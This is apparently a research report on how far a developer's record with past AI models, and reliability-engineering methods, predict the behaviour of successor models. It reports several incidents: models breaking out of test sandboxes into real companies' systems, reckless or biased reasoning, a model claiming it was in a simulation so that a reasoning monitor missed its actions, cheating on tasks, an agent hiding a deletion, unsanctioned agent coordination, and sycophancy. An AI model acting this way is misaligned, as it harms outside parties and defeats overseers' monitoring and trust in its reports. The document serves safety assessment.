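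If the new model is more capable, the fact that earlier models never did something is weaker evidence that the new one won't, because the earlier models may have been unable to do it. The sandbox barrier that had stopped OpenAI's earlier models is an example. Evidence about things the earlier models could easily have done, such as insulting a user, should lose much less of its value. The assessor can therefore set aside evidence about failures that were beyond the old models' abilities.

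Changes in training affect the evidence about which of several possible actions a model tends to choose. Suppose earlier coding models admitted when they couldn't make a program pass its tests. If the developer now rewards a new model only for passing tests, the new model may learn to tamper with them, even if it is no more capable than its predecessor. The earlier models' honest reports came from training with different rewards.

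New affordances reduce the amount of earlier exposure that counts, since a model that could not spend money has no record of spending it safely. The assessor should also check the list of affordances by experiment. Ladkin describes developers who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that their software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A developer can be just as wrong about whether a model has internet access.

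Users and uses can change while the model stays the same. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a guide to arguing that autonomous systems are safe, describe a traffic-light detection model trained on images from Germany, the United States and Brazil. It scored 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on a Brazilian one, on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed lights and false alarms. A language model's record in English-language customer service may carry over just as poorly to legal advice in Portuguese. Use also tends to change with capability, because people give harder and more consequential work to a model they think can do it.

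A change in use can make a record look better than it should. In California, companies testing self-driving cars report each time a human driver takes over or the system hands back control. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the lowest rate for any manufacturer fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. But the reports do not give the type of road, and drivers who have come to trust a car may take over less often even if its software has not changed. People could likewise report fewer problems with an AI model because they trust it and have stopped checking its work.

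Removing or weakening a safeguard undermines the evidence about every failure it used to prevent, as happened with the Therac-25. Adding one is usually safer. Salako and colleagues consider adding to a system an independent monitor that can trigger the safe action by itself. The new system should fail only where the old one would have, so its failure rate shouldn't be higher. They still allow for some doubt, because adding protection occasionally makes a system less safe. With AI models, a safeguard that worked on the old model may also work less well on the new one, as OpenAI's monitors did on GPT-6 Astra.

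The table shows how an assessor can measure each kind of change, and how much of the necessary information developers tend to make public.

| Change | What to compare | What developers usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Both models' results on the same dangerous tasks, with the same tools and the same effort to draw out their abilities | Benchmark scores and some tests of dangerous capabilities |
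| Training data and methods | How often each model shows a particular behaviour when given the same prompts | Broad types of data and method, but seldom the amounts or the rules for rewarding answers |
| Affordances | Tools, permissions, credentials and time without human checks, and the share of use that involves each | Product features, but seldom how often customers switch them on |
| Users and uses | Samples of old and new use, sorted by task, language, length and what is at stake | Total users and occasional studies of what people do, but seldom linked to failures |
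| Safeguards | How often each safeguard acts, and what the model does without it | Types of safeguard and some test results, but seldom records of what they blocked |

Developers have some good reasons for these gaps. A detailed description of a filter helps people get round it, and usage records contain private conversations. A developer could still share this material confidentially with an outside assessor. Public information is scarcest about training, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Outsiders can infer little from that summary about how a successor's behaviour will differ.

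The comparison also depends on knowing which model produced which part of the record. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for field data that are recent, authentic and traceable to versions of the system. An incident report that mentions only "ChatGPT" does not meet this standard, because OpenAI has offered many models under that name, sometimes several at once. An assessor can count such a report against the developer, but can't use it to tell whether a particular change made things better or worse.

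### Why retraining is hard to treat as a small change

ISO's approach to modified components relies on engineers being able to trace which functions and safety requirements a change affects, as they can with a patch to ordinary software. Morikawa and Matsubara's *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) argues that engineers can't trace the effects of retraining in fine detail because a trained model's internal structure is very difficult to understand. It concludes that the whole system needs revalidating after any retraining. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) also warns that the nature of machine learning makes it difficult to reuse parts of earlier safety assessments.

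*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of methods for making machine learning safe, found that updating a model with data from its operation has no clear counterpart in software engineering. The few methods for doing so typically could not provide the assurance that a safety-critical system needs.

Bloomfield and colleagues go further, writing that data from earlier versions probably can't support a reliability claim about a machine-learning component, because no one can explain how the models work. For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes fit a trend to the failure rates of successive versions and project it forward. But reliability does not always improve from one version to the next, so even with such a trend, Bloomfield and colleagues would want some road testing of every version.

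If this is right, an AI developer's track record is of little use for estimating how often its next model will fail. The reasoning seems sound within its limits, because someone who can't explain why the old model behaved well can't show that the reason still applies after retraining. Research into the internal workings of neural networks has advanced since 2021, but no one can yet trace the effects of a training run the way an engineer traces the effects of a changed line of code.

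Consistency across past versions can also be evidence about the next one, even without an explanation. If earlier batches of a drug were consistent, a doctor may have good evidence that a new batch will work like the last one without knowing how the drug works. Similarly, if many past rounds of retraining left a behaviour unchanged, that is some evidence that the next round will too. This kind of evidence needs a history of comparisons between releases, and it is weaker when the next change is larger than the earlier ones.

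The extent of retraining also matters. If the parameters are identical, which a developer can prove by comparing hashes of the files, the assessor can concentrate on the model's instructions, settings, affordances, uses and safeguards. If the developer has trained the old model a little further, its old behaviour is a reasonable starting point, although even brief training can change important behaviour. The old record is least informative about a model trained from scratch on different data, even if the developer sells it under almost the same name.

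Morikawa and Matsubara suggest that engineers can depend less on the trained component by putting an independent safety monitor around it and applying the strict safety requirements to the monitor. In a machine with a few clear limits, such as a maximum speed, the monitor can be simple and can stay the same when the component changes, so the monitor's track record still applies. For a language model, this works best where the limits are equally clear, as with a rule that blocks every payment above $1,000 regardless of which model requests it. A filter that has to recognise dangerous biology in ordinary conversation is usually a trained model itself, so its track record may not apply after its developer retrains it.

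Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend checking that a retrained component performs at least as well as the old version, then releasing it in stages, starting with a limited role. They note that keeping the old version has risks too, for example if it has a serious known flaw. A staged release lets the developer run both models on similar work at the same time, which removes many of the differences in users and uses. But even after 10,000 relevant tasks without a severe failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 per 10,000. That rate may be acceptable for a model that drafts emails but is far too high for one that controls a power grid.

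## Checking whether behaviour carried over between past releases

Developers have already replaced many models, so an assessor can check how well one model's record predicted the behaviour of the next. The assessor writes down what the earlier record would have led a reasonable person to expect, compares it with what the new model did, and looks for the change that explains any difference. The prediction must be one people could have made at the time, because after a failure it is easy to find an old warning that seems to point to it.

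### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o should have been easy to predict. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for nearly a year, and OpenAI counted five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in that time. The company expected this one to be fairly subtle. Anyone judging by the earlier record would have expected much the same assistant, slightly improved.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

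OpenAI traced the problem to training, where it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change rewarded answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an assistant that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the other results. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the model, and sycophancy can make a model more likeable.

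Even five good updates in a row would have been weak evidence about the next one, because the 95% upper bound on the chance of an update going wrong would still have been about 45%, however many people had used each update.

The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI said that more people were asking it for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. An overly agreeable answer does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop a medication than to someone naming a pet, so the same level of sycophancy would have done more harm in 2025 than in 2024.

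The episode also supports the view that deployment experience is valuable. Sycophancy shows up in ordinary conversation, and real use exposed it within days. OpenAI could also return to an earlier version, whose track record still applied.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

The incidents that developers disclosed between July and September 2026 were more serious. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four of them. It had already announced three and then found the fourth. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises that asked a Claude model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products.

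In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. One of the computers that installed it leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, and deleted a user's account. The other two incidents involved an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

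Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The problem was therefore not limited to one developer. An assessor would also need to know how the two companies' earlier models had behaved in similar tests to tell whether the behaviour carried over between releases.

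In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it no longer took those statements at face value and identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

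The evidence for biased reasoning in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic took the responses the model had received from outside systems during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of it. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps during the incident. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mentioned the possibility more often but acted much as before. It did abandon its original route when a message stated outright that it was dealing with a live public system.

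Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic replayed the run unchanged, the model accessed the company's system in about 69% of attempts. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and that access was mostly limited to reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

### What the earlier record had suggested

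The earlier record gave some warning of this kind of behaviour, but not of its severity. Anthropic had described milder cases in the reports it publishes with new models. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had taken reckless steps to look for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as worse cases of known faults, which seems right. But its pre-release tests had not detected misbehaviour this severe, and it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

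Anthropic could have predicted more if its record had been accurate. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation. Its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious. If it had noticed the January incident at the time, it would have had good reason to expect similar behaviour from later models in similar conditions.

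Training probably explains some of the difference between Mythos 5 and other Claude models. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. This second version did slightly worse on behavioural tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and its results were still comparable to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable.

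Anthropic now thinks leaving out those tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy scored about 2.8 on average, compared with about 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic still hasn't found a single root cause. The tests available at the time had made the two versions look nearly the same, which is worrying for anyone judging a successor.

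The monitor's performance did not carry over reliably from one model to the next either. Anthropic ran one of its internal monitors on the old transcripts and found that it would have flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning, and it missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions because the model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

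Another change in the July attack on Hugging Face was that OpenAI's agents worked together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Testing each agent alone can't always predict how a group will behave, according to Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). A long record of single agents working for single users is therefore weak evidence about how large groups of them will behave, even if the model is the same.

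### Putting old and new models in the same situation

Real incidents are a poor basis for comparing models, because no two models face the same circumstances. Anthropic therefore built simulations of these incidents and ran eight models through them. In one, Anthropic gave the model a hacking exercise it could not solve within the permitted limits, and counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In another, the model did ordinary software and data work, and Anthropic counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

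| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, an assessor who predicted that each model would behave like the previous one in its product line would have been off by only 1 percentage point for Opus 4.7, but by 17 for Opus 4.8 and 49 for Mythos 5.1. The Opus models' attempts to leave the sandbox fell steadily, so following that trend would have predicted them better. But between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, severely harmful actions became more common even as those attempts became less common. Evidence that one behaviour carries over well between releases is therefore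 not enough to show that another does, even when the two seem closely related.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 clearly improved on Mythos 5 in both simulations. Anthropic still calls their rates of harmful action concerning, which is a fair description of a model that takes severely harmful actions in nearly a third of runs. The two newest models also did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the hacking exercise, which an assessor would miss by looking only at the improvement since Mythos 5.

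The percentages come from tests in which an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often customers create similar conditions, so the percentages can't be read as estimates of how often these models do harm in real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. They might behave better in reality, but an assessor can't rely heavily on this because Mythos 5 had also said its situation was simulated when it was on the real internet.

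In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The two versions of Opus 4.8 had the same origin and faced the same simulation, so this is good evidence that a change in training alone can stop behaviour from carrying over.

### Traits that stayed stable or improved

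Some measured behaviours have been much steadier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity tasks by using shortcuts or prohibited actions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. Its successors GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 11.4% and 12.6%, so GPT-5.4's rate would have been a good prediction for both. If the successors had about as many runs, chance alone could easily account for the differences.

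This stability may not extend beyond AISI's tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR used different tasks and its own definition of cheating, so both results can be correct. An assessor could reasonably expect the next model to cheat at a similar rate in AISI's tests, but should be less sure how often it will cheat on a customer's project.

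A stable rate of cheating can also hide growing harm. According to CyberScoop, AISI found that more capable models were not more likely to cheat, and its researchers thought training methods were responsible. But a more capable model may cheat more effectively. If a successor cheats in the same 12% of runs but hides it better, it will look more honest in a record that depends on users noticing. Asking the models whether they cheated is not a good substitute, since AISI found that they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts.

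Anthropic's measurements of biased reasoning, for example, show improvement. Most models from the Claude 4 series averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9 on the same 10-point scale, whereas Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been tracking this behaviour closely while it trained those two models, so it probably had not tuned them to do well on this test. The improvement was not steady, however, as Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and the later Mythos 5 about 4. Anthropic also built the test from scenarios that had provoked biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, which tends to make any model not used to select the scenarios look better by comparison.

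OpenAI's next two Astra models changed in opposite directions. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking for permission before going ahead with tasks. The company attributed part of the difficulty to the model's greater persistence, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI's tests caught the change in behaviour, and the company withheld the model in September 2026.

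By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in an independent comparison, at 0.8%. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had warned in Science Media Centre's collection of reactions that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the cause. An outside test with private questions partly addresses that concern, but cheating is only part of what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra.

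### Differences among one developer's models

That comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its test of cheating gives agents 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In one that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

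Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The two belong to different product lines as well as different generations, so this is not a clean comparison of a model with its successor. The gap could reflect the models' size, their training, or progress between generations. But it does show that knowing a model comes from Google helps an assessor little in predicting how often it cheats. Even among the Gemini 4 models, the rate ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

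Anthropic's Opus models allow a closer comparison. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The Opus 5.5 figure is quite uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, but it probably did improve on Opus 5. OpenAI's results were more consistent across models, since its four best took the top four places. The developer's name therefore seems to be a better guide to cheating for OpenAI's newest models than for Google's.

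One advantage of Gray Swan's results is that it publishes them for every model it tests, whether or not they are favourable to the developer. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI companies.

### What a few published cases can support

The cases show that behaviour can change sharply between releases, even after an update that the developer considers minor, and that good test results don't rule this out. They also show that some behaviours stay stable enough to predict. They can't show how common either outcome is, because nobody has published a list of releases with a judgement on whether behaviour carried over to each. Three known breaks would be a rate of 15% across 20 releases, but 1.5% across 200.

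Dramatic failures make news and uneventful releases don't, which makes breaks look more common than they are. Unnoticed breaks have the opposite effect because they go unreported, and the January incident shows that one can stay hidden for months. Companies also influence what outsiders report. METR disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. The post still included an unflattering finding about cheating, but readers can't know what other evaluators have left out.

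Researchers also measured mostly frequent traits. A few hundred runs are enough to estimate a cheating rate of 12% to within about 3 percentage points, but the rate of a one-in-a-million failure could rise a hundredfold from one model to the next without affecting the results.

An assessor with access to a developer could get a better sample by asking it to run the same private tests on every major model it has kept, including those it decided not to release. The developer would also record its prediction for each new model before seeing the results. After ten or so releases, the assessor could use the size of the errors to judge how far to trust the next prediction for each behaviour. Anthropic's comparison of eight models shows that rerunning old models is feasible, but Anthropic made the comparison only after the incidents, when it already knew which behaviours to look for.

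## Calculating how much a past record adds to confidence in a new system

Severe failures are usually too rare to show up when old and new models are run through the same tests, so an assessor has to reason from long periods of use without one. Reliability researchers have worked on this problem since at least the 1990s, mostly for nuclear plants and, later, self-driving cars. One method treats a developer's earlier products as a sample of what that developer makes. Another compares a new system with the one it replaces.

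### Earlier products as a sample

In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, Littlewood and Wright (1995) considered a developer that has built several similar products. Each product has its own unknown probability p of failing on a demand, which is an occasion when it has to work. The values of p all come from one distribution, also unknown, which describes how reliable the developer's products tend to be. When an earlier product works well, the assessor learns something about the distribution, and therefore about a product that nobody has used yet.

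Littlewood and Wright used a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, of which a matters more here. When b is 1, the chance that a product's p is below some value x is x^a. About 85% of the developer's products then fail less than once in ten million demands if a is 0.01, but only about 0.03% do if a is 0.5, so a small a describes an excellent developer. In the first row of their results, the assessor starts with hardly any opinion about the developer and treats every a between 0 and 1, and every b between 1 and 2, as equally likely.

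Three earlier products have each handled 10 million demands without failing. The table gives the chance that a fourth product will handle its next 10 million without failing.

| What the assessor has seen | Chance of no failure in the next 10 million demands |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 |
| 10 million clean demands on each of the three earlier products | 0.75 |
| 10 million clean demands on the fourth product itself | 0.96 |
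| Both | 0.99 |

The earlier products' records raise the chance that the fourth product will not fail from 6% to 75%, a large gain for someone with no other evidence. The remaining chance of failure is still one in four, and Littlewood and Wright call the contribution modest compared with that of the product's own record. Once the fourth product has a record, the records of the other three reduce its remaining chance of failure from about 4% to 1%. Using them takes the developer little extra work, because it already has the data.

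The figure of 0.96 is consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's result that a clean run gives only an even chance of another equally long one, because their observer had no useful beliefs about the failure rate. The assessor here allows for values of *a* close to 0, at which most products almost never fail, so a long clean run is good evidence that this product is one of them.

Littlewood and Wright also warn against summarising these results with an average failure probability. After three failure-free predecessors, the fourth product's average failure probability is still about 1.4% per demand, even though it has a 75% chance of surviving 10 million demands. The average is high because it includes a small chance that the product is very unreliable.

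### Why the number of products matters

The figure of 0.75 hardly changed when Littlewood and Wright tried other ranges for a and b. In a footnote, they conjectured that if k − 1 products have each survived the same number of demands, the chance that the k-th product also survives that many approaches (k − 1)/k as the number of demands grows.

A product will probably survive n demands if its p is below about 1/n, and will probably fail if its p is much higher, so the chance of survival for a given a is roughly n^(−a). Averaging this over all values of a from 0 to 1 gives about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. When n is 10 million, ln n is about 16.1 and the average is 0.06, as in the table.

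The chance that k products all survive is roughly n^(−a) multiplied by itself k times, or n^(−ka), which averages about 1/(k ln n). For the first k − 1 products alone, the average is 1/((k − 1) ln n). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the k-th product survives if all its predecessors did:

[1/(k ln n)] / [1/((k − 1) ln n)] = (k − 1)/k.

With one clean predecessor, the chance that the next product is also clean is 1/2. With three it is 3/4, with nine it is 9/10, and reaching 99% would take 99. This is Littlewood and Strigini's formula x/(x + t) again, applied to products instead of hours.

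The number of demands cancels out because the new product has to survive as many as each of the old ones did. If the target stays at 10 million demands but each of the three earlier products has survived a billion, the same approximation gives 0.79 instead of 0.75. If instead each had survived only 10 million but there were a fourth such product, it would give 0.80. So one more product raises the result slightly more than a hundredfold increase in the use of the existing three does.

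Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, found a similar pattern, but also that testing each earlier system for longer eventually adds almost no confidence. In one example, an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that a development process produces flawless systems at least 90% of the time. If flawed systems fail once in 1,000 demands, ten earlier systems that each pass 10,000 tests reduce the doubt to about 2.1%, and fifty such systems reduce it to about 0.05%. If the ten systems each pass a million tests instead, the doubt stays at about 2.1%, because 10,000 tests would already have exposed nearly every flaw.

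The result is different if flawed systems fail only once in a million demands. Increasing the number of systems from ten to fifty then reduces the doubt only from 5.0% to 4.8%, whereas increasing the tests of each system from 10,000 to a million reduces it to 2.9%. For severe failures, each model needs enough exposure to reveal a flaw before adding more models reduces the doubt much.

The assessor's starting beliefs can also matter more than the record. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor is already certain that the developer's products fail, on average, no more than once in 100,000 demands. The assessor gives the fourth product a 0.969 chance of surviving before seeing any data, and a 0.970 chance after three predecessors have survived without failure. An expert who is very confident in a new product "because of our experience" may therefore have been nearly as confident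 without that experience.

### Comparing a system with the one it replaces

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, raise two objections to this kind of model. The assessor has to state beliefs about every distribution that the family of products might have, and has to show that the products are similar, which is often hard with software. The researchers propose a simpler measure, the no-worse confidence φ, which is the probability that a new system is at least as safe as the single old system it replaces.

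On its own, φ supports very little. Suppose the assessor knows exactly how often the old system fails, and calls this probability pA. The new system's expected failure probability could then be as high as

1 − φ(1 − pA).

If φ is 0.95 and pA is tiny, this is about 5%. The assessor has given a 5% chance that the new system is worse but hasn't said how much worse, so it might fail every time. A few successful tests would rule that out, but ruling out slightly unsafe systems takes much longer.

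Littlewood and colleagues show that using beliefs about an old system as the starting beliefs about a new one can make an assessor too confident, even when the new system is certainly an improvement. Suppose an assessor thinks the old system had a 50% chance of being flawless, a 25% chance of failing once in 1,000 demands and a 25% chance of failing every time. The assessor knows that engineers have changed the system so that any flaw that would have made it fail every time now makes it fail only once in 1,000 demands. The new system then passes 100 tests. Starting from the old beliefs, the chance that it still has a flaw is 31%, but the correct figure is about 48%. The correct figure is higher because the engineers have replaced any obvious flaw, which the tests would have caught, with a subtle one that the tests will probably miss. An AI developer that trains away its model's most conspicuous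 misbehaviour may have a similar problem.

### The lowest confidence the evidence allows

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates. Assessors seldom have evidence for that much detail, and when a record contains no failures, the details they make up can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few beliefs that an assessor can defend. The result is the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs would give.

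*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to self-driving cars. The calculation for a single car without a predecessor uses five quantities.

- x is the car's unknown probability of a fatal accident per mile.
- r is the highest acceptable value of x. Here it is 10^−8, or one fatal accident in 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States.
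- ε is the engineering goal, the much lower rate that the developer aims for. Here it is 10^−10.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal. Here it is 0.9.
- n is the number of miles the car has driven without a fatal accident.

The assessor wants the lowest possible value of P(x ≤ r | n), the probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, given n clean miles. In the worst case, there is a probability θ that the car only just meets its goal, and a probability 1 − θ that its rate is just above r. A car just above r is unacceptable, but of all unacceptable cars it is the most likely to get through the test. This gives

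confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − r)^n].

The car must drive 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident for the assessor to be 95% confident that it is acceptable. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is acceptable, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to improve the odds by a factor of about 2.1. A car that just meets its goal has a 99% chance of driving that far without a fatal accident, which is about 2.1 times the 47% chance for a car just above r.

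The 3/n bound, which uses no prior belief, would require about 300 million miles, so most of the confidence comes from θ. At the slightly higher human rate of 1.09 × 10^−8 that Zhao and colleagues used, the requirement is 69 million miles with a θ of 0.9 and 476 million with a θ of 0.1. One of these researchers made the same point in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writing that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have beforehand.

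### Adding the predecessor's record

Suppose the developer replaces version A of the car with version B. The two versions have unknown fatal accident rates xA and xB, and have driven nA and nB miles without a fatal accident. The no-worse confidence φ is P(xB ≤ xA), the probability that B's rate is no higher than A's. The assessor wants the lowest value of P(xB ≤ r | nA, nB).

Salako and colleagues solve this for an assessor who has the same confidence θ that each version meets the engineering goal. When φ is greater than θ, the answer is

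confidence = G / (G + S + W), where

G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(nA + nB)

S = (φ − θ)(1 − r)^(nA + nB)

W = (1 − φ)(1 − r)^nB

G stands for the possibility that both versions just meet the goal, S for the possibility that both are slightly unacceptable, and W for the possibility that version A is almost perfect and version B is slightly unacceptable. The formula leaves nA out of W because an almost perfect car would be practically certain to have a clean record. Salako and colleagues set the best possible rate at 10^−15, which is close enough to zero to ignore. The worst case also includes a probability 1 − φ that version A has a fatal accident on every mile, but its first clean mile rules this out.

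With θ at 0.9 and φ at 0.95, the starting weights of G, S and W are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.05. If version A has driven 75.5 million clean miles, version B needs about 51 million for 95% confidence, compared with 75.5 million without version A's record. The record reduces the miles version B needs by about 25 million, so each old mile counts for about a third of a new one.

The table shows how many clean miles version B needs for other values of φ and other records, with θ still at 0.9.

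| Version A's clean miles | φ from 0.5 to 0.9 | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 87 million | 81 million | 77 million |
| 75.5 million | 88 million | 51 million | 12 million |
| 460 million | 92 million | 17 million | 0 |
| 7.55 billion | 164 million | 87 million | 0 |

A higher φ helps a great deal once it is above θ, which is 0.9 here. Between 0.5 and 0.9, neither a higher φ nor version A's record helps. The assessor has a 10% doubt that version B meets its goal. If φ is 0.9 or lower, there is at least a 10% chance that B is worse than A, so the worst case can put all of that doubt into W, where A's clean record does nothing to reduce it. If φ is 0.95, only half the doubt fits in W. The other half has to go into S, where A is as bad as B, and every clean mile A has driven makes that less likely.

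In their 2020 work, Zhao and colleagues required confidence in the engineering goal only for version A. If A had driven 69 million clean miles, B needed none when φ was 1, about 19 million when φ was 0.99 and about 170 million when φ was 0.8, far more than the 69 million A needed by itself. They consider why an assessor should not ignore A and test B from scratch. They answer that A's assessment started from a strong belief that it met its goal, while B's started from the weaker belief that it was probably no worse than A. They also think it may be unwise to discard knowledge, though they would compare the results with and without it.

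### How too good a record can raise the requirement

The bottom row of the table looks wrong because a longer clean record for version A increases the miles version B needs to be accepted. With φ at 0.95, B needs 17 million miles if A has driven 460 million clean miles, but 87 million if A has driven 7.55 billion.

A car that meets the goal of 10^−10 has only about a 47% chance of driving 7.55 billion miles without a fatal accident, whereas an almost perfect car is nearly certain to do so. Such a record is therefore evidence that A is almost perfect. But in the worst case, A is almost perfect only in possibility W, where B is unacceptable, so the same evidence makes W more probable.

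Salako and colleagues rightly expect readers to object to this. Few people would believe that if the old car turns out to be superb, the new one must be just bad enough to miss the standard. But the assessor gave only an overall φ, which doesn't rule this out, since B could be better than A when A is poor and worse when A is excellent.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the problem with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be able to say that B is no worse than A with probability φ whatever A's true failure rate is. More clean miles on A then always increase confidence in B, or at least never reduce it. As A's record becomes unlimited, the lowest confidence in B approaches

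φ(1 − ε)^nB / [φ(1 − ε)^nB + (1 − φ)(1 − r)^nB].

This is the formula for a single car with φ in place of θ. If B has not been on the road, nB is 0 and the confidence is φ. No record for A, however long, can raise an assessor's confidence in an untested B above φ. If φ is 0.92, for example, B needs about 51 million miles of its own for 95% confidence, even if A has driven forever.

Adding an independent safety monitor to an existing car can justify the stronger belief, but having a better team build a new car to the same specification usually can't. Past experience may show that 95% of cars built by the better team are at least as safe as those built by the older method, but the existing car might have been unusually safe.

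### The same system in new conditions

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies the conservative method to a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. The car has driven in a city through autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to know how safe it will be there in spring and summer. Safety is measured by scenario, a short sequence of events on the road, and the car may fail in at most one scenario in 1,000. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets a goal ten times as strict in each season. Dangerous scenarios make up 14% of scenarios in winter and 9% in summer, and on that basis the assessor sets φ at 0.9.

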